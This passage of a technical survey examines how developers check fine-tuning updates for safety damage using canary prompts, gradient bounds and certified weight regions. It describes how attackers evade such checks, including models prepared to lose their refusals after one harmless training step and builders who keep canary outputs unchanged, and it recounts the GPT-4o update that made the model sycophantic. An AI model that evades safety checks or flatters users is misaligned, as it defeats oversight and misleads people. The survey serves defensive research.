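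None of the studies includes a watching attacker or an informed one. The closest test is Shire and Kim's attack on the estimated-rate check, because keeping benign scores unchanged defeats any check that uses only those scores. That check caught 92% of the damage from ordinary updates, but an attacker who knew what to leave unchanged got past it several times. The other checks may do no better against an attacker who knows what they measure.

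### What the results imply for first-order checks

All three studies measured canary readings by running the updated model. The readings changed enough to separate some harmful updates from harmless ones. A first-order check also depends on such changes, but the studies don't show that the inner product of a canary gradient and the update would have predicted them.

Some of the readings would need to change before a first-order check could use them. Parekh's score is a squared distance from the old hidden states. Ignoring the details of the autoencoder, the score is zero before the update and can only rise, so its gradient there is zero and a first-order check would predict no change for any update. The developer would have to predict the change in the hidden states and then square it. Shire and Kim's canary counts prompts above a threshold. That count has no useful gradient either, though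 the average probe score does.

Antonelli and colleagues' perplexities are better suited to first-order prediction, but for small updates their score, d, depends on the direction of the update and hardly at all on its size. Halving a small update roughly halves both the mean drop and the standard deviation, so d barely changes. One advantage is that an attacker couldn't escape the detector just by taking smaller steps. But a harmless update that lowers every target's perplexity by a trivial amount could set off the alarm, and shrinking the update wouldn't help it pass.

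Their attack results also give some reason to doubt a linear prediction. With LoRA on Llama3 8B, the share of test requests that produced at least one harmful answer was 0% after one training step and 96% after two. Perplexity may have changed more smoothly, since a small shift in probabilities can switch a model from refusing to answering. Still, a check based only on the first step could have badly underestimated the effect of the second.

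Test-time training is still a promising place to try a first-order check. The provider returns to the same weights after every request, so it could compute the canary gradients once and reuse them for every customer. Researchers could test this simply by saving the updates that Antonelli and colleagues already generate, predicting each perplexity drop from the stored gradients, and checking whether the predictions separate harmful updates from harmless ones as well as the measured drops did. Until someone runs that experiment, the best direct evidence for first-order prediction is the rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.79 that Luo and colleagues found in a setting with no attacker.

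## What does a passed check guarantee?

A passed first-order check limits how much each canary's loss should rise. It limits another harm only to the extent that some combination of the canary gradients resembles that harm's gradient. The remaining risk depends on the update's size and on curvature. A calibrated false-alarm rate, by contrast, describes how often the check flags harmless updates and puts no limit on the damage from harmful ones.

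### From canary limits to a limit on harm

Suppose the developer wants to prevent a harm, such as a rise in the average refusal loss over all dangerous requests users might send. Let h be the gradient of that loss at the current weights, and let gᵢ be the gradient of canary i. An update Δ passes if every predicted rise gᵢ·Δ is at most τᵢ and the length of Δ is at most r.

To connect the canaries to the harm, choose a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each canary and split h into two parts:

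h = Σλᵢgᵢ + (h − Σλᵢgᵢ)

The inner product of Δ with the first part is Σλᵢ(gᵢ·Δ), which is at most Σλᵢτᵢ for a passing update. Its inner product with the second part can't exceed the product of their lengths, r‖h − Σλᵢgᵢ‖. Curvature adds at most Lr²/2, where L is an upper limit on the harm's second derivative in every direction, at every point within r of the current weights. Therefore

rise in harm ≤ Σλᵢτᵢ + r‖h − Σλᵢgᵢ‖ + Lr²/2

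The first term is covered harm, which the developer can reduce by tightening the thresholds. The second is uncovered harm, which the developer can reduce only by adding better canaries or making smaller updates. The third is curvature error.

The multipliers can't be negative because the check limits rises in canary losses but not falls. For example, training a model to refuse everything lowers the loss on refusal canaries, so the update passes even though the model has become useless. A developer who also limits falls can use negative multipliers, with |λᵢ|τᵢ in place of λᵢτᵢ.

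The inequality holds for any allowed multipliers, so the developer can pick the ones that give the lowest total. If all the thresholds are positive, no first-order bound can then be lower than the sum of the first two terms, because some passing update has a predicted harm equal to that sum.

### An example with three weights

Suppose a model has three weights and two canaries, with gradients g₁ = (1, 0, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1, 0). The harm has gradient h = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Each canary has a limit of 0.01, and updates have length at most 0.05. This example ignores curvature for now.

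With multipliers of 0.6 and 0, the covered term is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and the uncovered term is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the bound is 0.046. The update (0.01, 0, 0.049) passes and raises the harm by 0.0452. Reducing the first multiplier to about 0.44 lowers the bound to 0.0452, so no passing update can raise the harm by more than that.

Without canaries, the worst update would raise the harm by 0.05. The two canaries therefore reduce this worst-case increase by less than a tenth, even though the first has a cosine of 0.6 with the harm. Stricter thresholds wouldn't help much, because even with both limits at zero, the update (0, 0, 0.05) would pass and raise the harm by 0.04.

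Adding a third canary with gradient (0, 0, 1) and the same limit reduces the bound to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.014, because h then lies in the span of the three canary gradients. A near-duplicate of the first canary, with gradient (0.99, 0, 0.14), would have reduced it only to about 0.042.

### Measuring the canaries instead

A measured check limits the actual rise in each canary's loss, including the part due to curvature. To see how this changes the bound, subtract Σλᵢ times the canary losses from the harm, and call the result the remainder. The measured check limits the subtracted part directly, to Σλᵢτᵢ. Only the remainder still needs a Taylor approximation, and its gradient is h − Σλᵢgᵢ. The bound becomes

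rise in harm ≤ Σλᵢτᵢ + r‖h − Σλᵢgᵢ‖ + Kr²/2

where K limits the curvature of the remainder. If the canaries closely resemble the harm, the remainder is almost flat and K is small, so measuring removes most of the curvature error. If they curve differently from the harm, K can be as large as L or larger.

Both bounds contain the same uncovered term. In the example, measuring the two canaries would still leave the third weight almost unconstrained, unless the canary losses happened to curve in that weight's direction.

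### The harm gradient and the curvature are unknown

A developer who knew h could use it as a canary gradient, and the uncovered term would vanish. In practice, developers don't know h exactly, because the harm includes requests that nobody has thought to test. They can roughly estimate coverage by setting aside some harmful prompts, averaging the gradients of their refusal losses, and finding the combination of canary gradients closest to that average. If the combination has a cosine of 0.9 with the average, 44% of the average's length is still uncovered. Reducing this to 10% takes a cosine of 0.995. The estimate applies only to harms that resemble the prompts set aside.

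The curvature limit L is also unknown. With r = 0.05, an L of 10 adds 0.0125 to the bound, which nearly doubles the result for three canaries. An L of 100 adds 0.125, more than all the other terms in the example combined. A long series of small updates can also accumulate curvature error that is hard to detect in any one step.

Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, use a similar curvature bound to keep neural-network controllers safe during training. They write that the curvature constants are difficult to compute exactly for neural networks, so they estimate them from recent candidate updates. They measure safety at the proposed weights. If any measurement violates its limit, they multiply their curvature estimates by a fixed factor and compute a more cautious update.

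This correction works because Cao and colleagues measure the quantities they want to protect. A developer can correct the curvature estimate for a canary in the same way, but not for a harm that no canary measures.

In one experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a network to learn a curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4 for every input from −3 to 3. The target curve went outside those limits in places. They enforced the limits at only 64 evenly spaced inputs, and the trained network's output levelled off at the limits without crossing them. Neighbouring test inputs were less than 0.1 apart, so a reasonably smooth curve could barely exceed the limits between them. Nobody knows how to lay out prompts for a language model in a comparable grid.

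### Testing before the update

The coverage bound needs gradients, and computing them requires access to the weights. The theorem of Bakman and colleagues shows that an auditor without that access cannot make up for it by questioning the model before the update, however thoroughly.

The theorem applies to any non-empty list of forbidden question-and-answer pairs and any training data, apart from some degenerate cases. If a model gives none of the forbidden answers, questioning it can't show whether that would still be true after one gradient step on that data, whatever the step size.

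The proof uses the rewriting of two linear layers described earlier, from W₂W₁ to (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁). For a single numerical output and a squared loss, the output on an input x₀ after one step of size η is

f⁺(x₀) = f(x₀) − η[(x̄·x₀)W₂S⁻¹W₂ᵀ + x̄ᵀW₁ᵀSW₁x₀] + η²(W₂W₁x̄)(x̄·x₀)

Here S = AᵀA, and x̄ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. Whoever builds the model can choose A so that f⁺(x₀) equals any forbidden answer.

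A first-order check can detect this if x₀ is a canary and the reading is the output itself. The matrix A affects only the term in η, which is the change that a first-order check predicts. The prediction leaves out the η² term, but that term is the same for every A. The two-weight models from earlier were similar, with the prediction off by 0.01 for both. A measured check also detects the change at x₀, because it runs after the update.

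Neither check is safe if the model's builder knows the canaries. In an extension of the theorem, Bakman and colleagues show that the builder can set the model's outputs on m chosen inputs after the update if the hidden layer has more than m + 1 units and some further conditions hold. With 100 canaries and one harmful question, 103 units are enough. The builder could keep all 100 canary outputs unchanged and still make the model give the forbidden answer to the harmful question. A measured check would pass, and the first-order predictions would differ from zero only by the small η² term.

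This attacker has to control the starting weights and know both the canaries and the training data in advance. The supplier of an open-weight model might guess that customers will fine-tune on a popular public dataset, but would have more trouble guessing private canaries.

### One step on 32 harmless examples

To show that real language models can have this problem, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B on the sum of two losses. The first rewards safe answers at the current weights. The second rewards harmful answers at the weights the model would have after one gradient step on 32 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then took one real step on various harmless datasets. The table shows the share of responses to AdvBench's harmful requests that a separate safety classifier rated as safe:

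| | Ordinary Llama | Prepared Llama | Prepared Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| After a step on the same 32 examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| After a step on other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 23.2% |
| After a step on Dolly, another instruction dataset | 98.7% | 22.3% | 8.0% |
| After a step on GSM8K, a set of maths problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 85.3% |

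The effect carried over to similar training data but was much weaker with maths problems. It also depended on the step size. The preparation worked for steps of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, but at 10⁻⁵ the models either failed the tests beforehand or didn't get worse afterwards. This fits the role of r in the coverage bound, since a very small update can do less hidden damage.

A measured check would easily catch these models. The share of safe responses on AdvBench fell by more than 85 percentage points in both models, although AdvBench wasn't part of the preparation, so a few dozen ordinary refusal prompts would reveal the damage. Bakman and colleagues point out that someone who knows a fixed benchmark could add its questions to the preparation data. They mean benchmarks run before the update, but a builder who knows the canaries could try the same approach by also rewarding correct canary answers after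 the step.

A first-order check might do worse. The preparation keeps the loss on refusals low before the update, and a loss near zero usually has a small gradient. The predicted rise could then be small even if the actual rise is large, because most of the actual rise would come from curvature. In the linear proof, the builder's changes affect only the first-order term. Comparing the predicted and actual refusal losses of the prepared models would show whether the check underestimates the rise.

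### Certified regions of weight space

Instead of approximating the effect of one update, a developer can look for a whole region of weight space where every setting of the weights behaves acceptably. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute such regions as follows:

1. Choose a specification, such as a minimum accuracy on an existing task.
2. Give every weight an interval around its current value. Together, the intervals form a box in weight space.
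3. For each test input, calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take with any weights in the box.
4. Count the input as correct only if the lowest possible score for the right answer beats the highest possible score for every other answer.
5. Widen the intervals as far as possible while this worst-case accuracy stays above the minimum.
6. Fine-tune the model by any method, and after each step move any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

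The third step is called interval bound propagation. For example, suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and then a weight between 1.9 and 2.1 to give the score of the model's answer. That score must lie between 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 and 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31. If no other answer can score above 1.5, the model's answer is the same for all weights in the box.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the training data or the training method, so it holds even if an attacker picks the data. It also doesn't require h or L for the specified behaviour, because the intervals account for every direction and all the curvature inside the box.

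However, the intervals can be much wider than the true range. Suppose a later part of the network subtracts a hidden value from itself. The true result is always 0, but if the hidden value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This overestimate grows with the depth and width of the network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the early layers of a deep network can be effectively frozen because even small changes there produce very wide output intervals.

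Their experiments were correspondingly small. They certified all the weights of an image classifier with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, but only the final classifier of ResNet18, a larger image network. For language tasks, they froze existing embedding models and certified a single linear layer on top, so no experiment certified a whole language model. The method gave useful guarantees for hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis, often with little loss on the new task.

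A large box can still leave little room to learn. When the small image classifier had to learn a second pair of digits without forgetting the first, its accuracy on the new pair averaged only 20%. The search had widened the intervals for weights that hardly affected the output and kept the intervals for important weights narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used some data from the new task to estimate which weights mattered for it, and froze 82.5% of the weights. This raised the average to 73%. Without data from the new task, the best average was 39%.

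### From test inputs to a specification

A certificate for a set of test inputs covers only those inputs, unless they are a random sample from a wider population. With a random sample, the developer can allow for sampling error. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give this allowance as √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for a failure rate between 0 and 1, where N is the number of test inputs and β is the chance of being wrong. With 1,000 inputs and β = 5%, it is about 3.9 percentage points. The final certificate must also use inputs that played no part in building the box, because otherwise the box may fit the sample too well.

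Most canary sets can't support a guarantee about other requests, because developers choose the canaries deliberately instead of sampling them at random. A certificate based on 16 prompts selected for their gradients would apply only to those 16 prompts. Even a random sample supports a guarantee only about average behaviour, so it offers little protection against rare trigger phrases.

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) lists every situation in which an unsafe action is possible, instead of sampling situations. Its agents learn to move around small grids with hazards such as holes in a frozen lake, and a programmed rule marks each move that could lead straight into a hazard. The method then looks for a box of weights in which the agent chooses a safe move in every listed situation, and confines later training to that box.

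Anisimov and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test of safety with a condition on probabilities to make the search possible. If two moves are safe and together have more than two-thirds of the probability, at least one of them has more than a third. The unsafe moves share less than a third, so the most likely move must be safe. With M safe moves, the threshold is M/(M + 1). The condition is stricter than necessary, but it changes smoothly with the weights, so the training process can optimise it.

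The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that every dangerous situation offers at least one safe action, that the starting agent already meets the probability condition, and that the agent always takes its most likely action. The last assumption excludes the random sampling that language models often use to choose their next token.

Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one map and then moved the holes and trained them again. They compared the certified box with ordinary fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that were important for the old map. The results for the smallest and largest maps were:

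| Map and method | Dangerous situations handled safely, old map | Safe episodes, old map | Success on new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| 4×4, weight penalty | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| 4×4, certified box | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8×8, ordinary fine-tuning | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8, weight penalty | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8×8, certified box | 100% | 100% | 88% |

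On the 4×4 map, ordinary fine-tuning damaged only 12% of the dangerous situations, but nine in ten episodes became unsafe because the agent's route ran through one of the damaged ones. The same kind of failure could occur even when the average score on canaries is high.

The certificate covers safety on the old map, but not safety on the new one or success on either. In a second game, agents collected good apples and avoided poisoned ones. The certified agents stayed safe on the old map, but their average reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Anisimov and colleagues hadn't included reward in the specification, so the box didn't protect it.

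The certified networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units and fewer than 75,000 weights. Even if interval bounds became tight enough for a model with billions of weights, a language model would still have too many situations to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, and no simple rule identifies the unsafe answers to each one.

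## Why can harmless training damage what the probes do not cover?

Harmless training can break a model's refusals even when a first-order check predicts no damage. The model may already do so well on the canaries that their gradients are close to zero, training may change direction after the check, or there may be no canary for the behaviour that broke.

### A canary at its minimum

Suppose a canary's loss is 50x², where x is one of the model's weights, and safety training has brought x to 0. The slope there is zero, so a first-order check predicts no change in the loss however far x moves. But moving x by 0.1 raises the loss by 50 × 0.1² = 0.5, and moving it by 1 raises the loss by 50. By the definition used so far, x is an uncovered direction, even though the canary's loss depends only on x.

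Canaries often end up near this point because safety training minimises the same refusal losses that developers like to use as canaries. Suppose a model can either refuse a request or comply, and its logit (the score it turns into a probability) is 7 higher for refusing than for complying. The model then refuses with probability 0.9991, and the loss on the refusal is 0.0009. An update that lowers the gap by 8 reduces the probability of refusal to 0.27, so the model will usually comply. The loss rises by 1.31, but the first-order prediction is a rise of 0.007, about 180 times too small.

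Averaging canary losses can produce a zero gradient even when no single canary is at its minimum. If two canaries have losses 25(x − 0.1)² and 25(x + 0.1)², their slopes at x = 0 are −5 and 5, so the slope of their average is zero. A step to x = 0.1 raises the second loss by 0.75. A gradient check on that canary alone predicts a rise of 0.5, which is too low but enough to trigger an alarm, while a check on the average predicts no change.

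### Margins, quadratic terms and measured checks

The simplest remedy is to measure a quantity that safety training doesn't flatten. In the refusal example, the gap between the two scores works well. If the gap is linear in the weights, its gradient is the same at 7 as at 0.7, and the check correctly predicts a fall of 8. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gap, subtracting the highest score among a set of compliance tokens from the highest score among a set of refusal tokens at the first position of the answer.

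Margins are also directly linked to what the model writes. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, consider a model that always picks the highest-scoring token. If the right token leads by at least γ at every position of an answer, the answer can't change unless some score moves by at least γ/2. The developer has to check the margin at each position, because the average can stay high while one token changes.

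A developer who prefers to keep the loss can add the quadratic term that a first-order check leaves out. The matrix of second derivatives is far too large to store, but when the model's answers match the target distribution, the Fisher information matrix F equals it. The developer samples answers to the canary prompts from the old model, computes the gradient s of each answer's log-probability, and uses

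½ΔᵀFΔ = ½ × average of (s·Δ)²

This can be computed from inner products alone, without building F. It fully corrects the 50x² example if that loss comes from such a model.

Even with the quadratic term, the prediction in the refusal example is 36 times too small. The term adds 0.029, for a total of 0.036. It is also hard to estimate, because nearly all of it comes from the one answer in about 1,100 that complies. Researchers often use fixed refusals instead of sampled answers, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix and, in this example, makes the term another 1,100 times smaller.

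A measured check has none of these problems and gives the true loss of 1.31. The extra forward passes are probably worthwhile for canaries that the model already passes with high confidence.

### How training can bend toward a sensitive direction

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why ordinary fine-tuning often damages safety. If safety depends on a small subspace of the weights, most harmless updates should miss it. With 1,000 sensitive dimensions among seven billion, a random update has only about 0.04% of its length inside that subspace. They argue that a training path can start at right angles to the subspace and then bend into it.

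Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights and H for that loss's matrix of second derivatives. The theory has three conditions:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions carry almost all the curvature of the safety loss. The d largest eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix are each at least λ, and the rest add up to at most ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the part of g inside those d directions has length at most ε.
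3. Curvature coupling: the vector Hg, which describes how the gradient changes as the model moves along it, has a part inside the sensitive subspace. Weighted by the square root of the Fisher matrix, that part has length at least γ.

Springer and colleagues analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

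The second condition keeps the first term almost entirely out of the sensitive subspace. The next term enters it by a distance that grows as t². Safety loss grows as the square of this distance, so it should grow as t⁴, with a lower bound of about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies that bound by 16.

For example, suppose two weights x and y start at 0, the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, and the safety loss is 50y². At first, fine-tuning pushes only x. As x grows, the −xy term pushes y too. After time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the safety loss is about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2.

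If the first gradient overlaps with the sensitive subspace, the distance grows in proportion to t and the safety loss grows as t². The quartic law therefore describes runs that looked safe at the start because their first gradient had no such overlap.

### How far the quartic law holds

The main theorems assume that the starting model's answers to safety prompts exactly match the ideal answers, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker local condition. Under the exact assumption, the average refusal loss is at its minimum, so a first-order check on that average would predict no damage in any direction, including the sensitive ones. The check would therefore fail even without curvature coupling.

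The proof of the t⁴ bound also has a gap, because it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. A change to the two-weight example shows that this matters. If the safety loss is instead 12.5(2y + y² − x²)², it still equals 50y² to second order at the starting point, so all three conditions hold with the same constants. But (1 + y)² − x² stays equal to 1 along the training path, so the bracket is always zero. The safety loss never rises, because the set of safe weights curves in the same way as the path.

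In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow the sensitive subspace to rotate during training, but they then require γ to exceed a constant that depends on the rotation. They don't measure γ, which they say would take too much computation for real models. They call the damage "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but their argument shows only how it can happen.

Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They computed Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. Some of this concentration is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

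They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. For each finished model, they compressed the weight changes with a random projection and computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ. This is twice the quadratic term described earlier, so a developer could also use it to check a candidate update. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, but it missed a set of 100 instruction examples that other researchers had selected for their harmful effect. Training on those examples raised Llama's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5. With LoRA, overlap and harmfulness had no clear relationship.

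Harmless data also had uneven effects. After full fine-tuning on 100 maths problems, harmfulness rose from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama. After LoRA training on the same problems, Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10, slightly below where it started. None of the experiments tracks safety loss over time, so they don't test the t⁴ law.

### Does recomputing the gradient help?

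Springer and colleagues conclude that first-order defences are insufficient because these defences address only the start of training. This is a good argument against checking the first gradient and then letting training run, but a much weaker one against a guard that acts at every step, because their theorem is about training that runs without correction.

In the original two-weight example, a guard that removes the y part of every step keeps y at zero, even if the developer never recomputes anything. A fixed guard fails when the sensitive direction changes as the weights move. Springer and colleagues make an exception for projections that the developer continuously updates to follow this change.

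A construction by Ma and colleagues shows how much it matters to update the gradient. In it, the canary loss is half the squared distance of the weights from the origin, so the weights must move along a circle to keep the loss constant. A guard that allows only movement at right angles to a stored gradient lets the weights move straight along a tangent, which takes them off the circle and raises the loss.

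Suppose each step is a tenth as long as the distance from the origin when the guard last recomputed the gradient. After 100 steps, the loss is 2.7 times its starting value if the guard recomputes the gradient at every step, and 1,024 times if it does so every ten steps. In both cases, every step has an inner product of exactly zero with the stored gradient.

They also prove a general limit. If β bounds the curvature of the canary loss and the guard recomputes its gradient every r steps, the loss can rise by at most

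½βr × (sum of the squared step lengths)

For a path of length S in n equal steps, this limit is βrS²/(2n). If the guard never recomputes the gradient, r equals n and the limit is βS²/2, however small the steps are. Recomputing at every step makes the limit n times smaller, so in principle a guard that does this can handle curvature if the steps are small enough. But the limit covers only the loss whose gradient the guard uses, and the coverage bound still applies to everything else.

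### Constraints that hold while behaviour breaks

Real training runs take large steps, and the behaviours people care about differ from the guard's probes. Ma and colleagues tested this by training Mistral-7B-Instruct to answer sentiment questions with code labels. The older answers they wanted the model to keep giving mostly followed formatting instructions, so this is evidence about forgetting in general, not about refusals.

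The guard used 48 old examples and recomputed their gradients at each of 128 steps. Whenever the proposed change would raise the old loss to first order, it removed the offending part. One version averaged the examples into a single constraint, while another had a separate constraint for each category. Ma and colleagues applied each version either to the gradient before it entered Adam or to the finished step. They also tried replay, which mixes old examples into the training data. The table gives averages over eight random seeds:

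| Protection | Old answers kept, first set | Old answers kept, stricter sets | New task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 3.7% | 92.4% |
| One constraint, before Adam | 97.8% | 54.6% | 92.0% |
| One constraint, after Adam | 7.1% | 3.7% | 93.2% |
| Separate constraints, before Adam | 96.7% | 77.4% | 89.0% |
| Separate constraints, after Adam | 70.7% | 24.3% | 93.6% |
| Replay of 10% | 97.8% | 74.0% | 93.8% |

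The first set has only 23 answers. The stricter sets have 60 each and require the model to reproduce the whole answer and stop in the right place.

Projecting Adam's finished step with a single constraint did almost nothing, even though every update satisfied the constraint. This is consistent with the earlier advice to project that step, because the advice concerns only the predicted change in the probes' loss, which was zero or negative. Using a separate constraint for each category after Adam helped a lot, which suggests that averaging had let gains in one category offset losses in another.

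Ma and colleagues don't isolate why projecting before Adam works so much better than correcting the finished step. One possible reason is that correcting only the finished step leaves the uncorrected gradients in Adam's running averages, and parts of them may get past the guard once the canary gradient has changed direction. A developer who projects before Adam still needs to check the finished step, because Adam can reverse the sign of the projected gradient's effect.

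The good final scores also don't reflect the damage that occurred during training. With one constraint before Adam, the model kept only 30% of the first set after 16 steps and 37% after 64, then recovered to 98%. Even a temporary drop matters for a service that answers users between updates. Replay stayed above 90% at both points, probably because it directly reduces the loss on old examples. The replayed examples can't include the canaries, which have to stay out of training.

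### Choosing data with little gradient conflict

A developer could instead try to filter the training data. A common theory is that the damage comes from gradient conflict, in which some harmless-looking examples have gradients that oppose the ones that taught the model to refuse. Removing those examples would keep the model safe if this were the only cause.

Guo, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning damaged safety to a comparable degree whether they used the most conflicting examples, the least conflicting ones or a random selection. Across the study, 100 harmless examples were enough to raise the share of harmful requests that succeeded from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

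This is hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose risk scores did separate damaging training examples from safer ones. The vanishing gradient may explain part of the difference, because a conflict score based on near-zero refusal gradients could mostly reflect noise, and their risk scores don't depend on those gradients.

Guo, Chen and colleagues argue instead that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal recognition of harmful requests mostly intact but disrupts the late layers that turn this recognition into a refusal. When they decoded the intermediate layers, the refusal signal still grew after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. Copying activations between the safe and damaged models also pointed to the final layer as the main cause. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase reduced attack success by 50% without changing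 the weights. If they are right, a model could pass a check on its middle layers even though it has stopped refusing, so a canary should test the output.

Their curvature measurements are harder to interpret. Safety training reduced the largest Fisher eigenvalues by about a factor of 100 in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then raised them by a factor of 11.2 in one type of weight matrix in the final layer. They treat this increase in curvature as a partial cause of the damage. But they computed the Fisher matrix from fixed refusals, whose gradients grow as the model becomes less confident in them, so the increase could partly result from the lost refusals.

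### Recalibrating during training

Two recent methods try to keep safety directions up to date. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, avoid a minimised refusal loss altogether. They have the model answer 50 harmful prompts, score the answers with a separate safety classifier, and estimate the gradient of the average safety score. For each weight matrix, they keep the 32 largest singular components of this gradient. The method then does two things:

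1. It makes a small update that raises the estimated safety score.
2. During the following training steps, it shrinks any part of the task update that would lower the score along the stored components.

After 16 steps, it computes new components and starts again. Qi and colleagues chose this interval by comparing the stored gradients with fresh ones. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the average cosine was still above 0.8 after 16 steps. That standard is fairly loose, since at a cosine of 0.8 the part of the new gradient perpendicular to the old one is 60% as long as the whole new gradient.

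Fine-tuning with *ASCENT* reduced the average success rate of the test attacks on the four models from 31.5% to 7.4%, and performance on the new tasks was at least as good as with the competing methods. Much of this reduction comes from the added safety updates, because the second step can remove at most half of any harmful component at the settings used. On two of the models, attack success was 32% after ordinary fine-tuning, 12% with one calibration and 8% with repeated calibration.

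Models were safer when the interval between safety updates was shorter. Averaged over all models and tasks, attack success was about 5.5% with an interval of 4, 7.5% with 16 and 11.7% with 24. Fresher gradients may not be the only reason, because an interval of 4 also gives four times as many safety updates as an interval of 16. The interval of 4 lowered task scores by about two points.

Qi and colleagues also tested the first-order prediction directly. At the update size they used, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in safety was 0.90 with the classifier that supplied the gradients and 0.82 with GPT-4o as an independent judge. At twice that size, the correlations fell to 0.74 and 0.65. These results are better than most of those from Luo and colleagues, but the test used only directions within the stored safety components, so it supports first-order prediction only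 for covered directions.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) recalibrates much less often, once after each of several fine-tuning jobs. It finds the main safety directions from 500 examples, projects task gradients mostly away from them, and penalises changes in the model's answers to safety prompts. After each job, it recomputes the directions and merges them with the old ones. It also measures the refusal rate on a separate canary set of 200 harmful prompts, and retrains on safety examples if the rate falls more than 5% below its original value.

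Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on medicine, law and code in turn. Its safety score, an average of refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 85.2 with *SafeAnchor* and to 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. With *SafeAnchor* but without the recomputed directions, it fell to 80.1. On the new domains, *SafeAnchor* had an average score of 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

The decline slowed but continued. After two more domains, the safety score was 81.6, a loss of about two points per domain. The canary triggered retraining after only three of 15 jobs, so most of the decline happened while the check was passing.

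The projection made each training step 17.8% longer. Finding the directions took about 12 minutes per domain, running the canaries about five, and any retraining about five more. A complete three-domain run took 7 hours and 47 minutes on two A100 processors. *ASCENT* recalibrates about five times in an 80-step run, and each time it generates and scores 50 answers, computes their gradients and decomposes every protected weight matrix.

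### The GPT-4o update without a sycophancy test

Recalibration can't protect a behaviour that nobody measures. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to roll back the update three days later.

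*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI had tested the update, not just predicted its effects. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Its ongoing research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the release process.

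Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive test results and user feedback, a decision it later called wrong. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when numerical results looked good.

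## Why can an adaptive attacker find directions the probes miss?

To first order, each canary reading covers at most one dimension of weight space, so 1,000 readings on a model with 8 billion weights leave at least 7,999,999,000 dimensions uncovered. An update in a random direction would have only about 0.035% of its length in the covered dimensions.

The number of uncovered dimensions doesn't by itself prove danger, because the harm's gradient must also have a component in them. If that gradient is a combination of the canary gradients, moving along the other 7,999,999,000 dimensions has no first-order effect on the harm. But in the earlier three-weight example, the canaries were nearly useless with only one uncovered dimension, because most of the harm's gradient pointed along it.

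The attacker must also be able to produce the update. A customer of a fine-tuning service supplies only text. With plain gradient descent, one step on five examples can move the weights only within a five-dimensional space. A larger dataset allows more directions, but training adds up the examples' gradients with positive coefficients, so many combinations still can't be produced. Some directions may not correspond to any text. Someone who supplies finished weights, such as the author of an adapter that others download, doesn't face these limits.

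The coverage bound limits how much harm an informed attacker can do. The harm a watching attacker can do is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much the developer's decisions reveal about the canaries.

### Hidden canaries as a linear sketch

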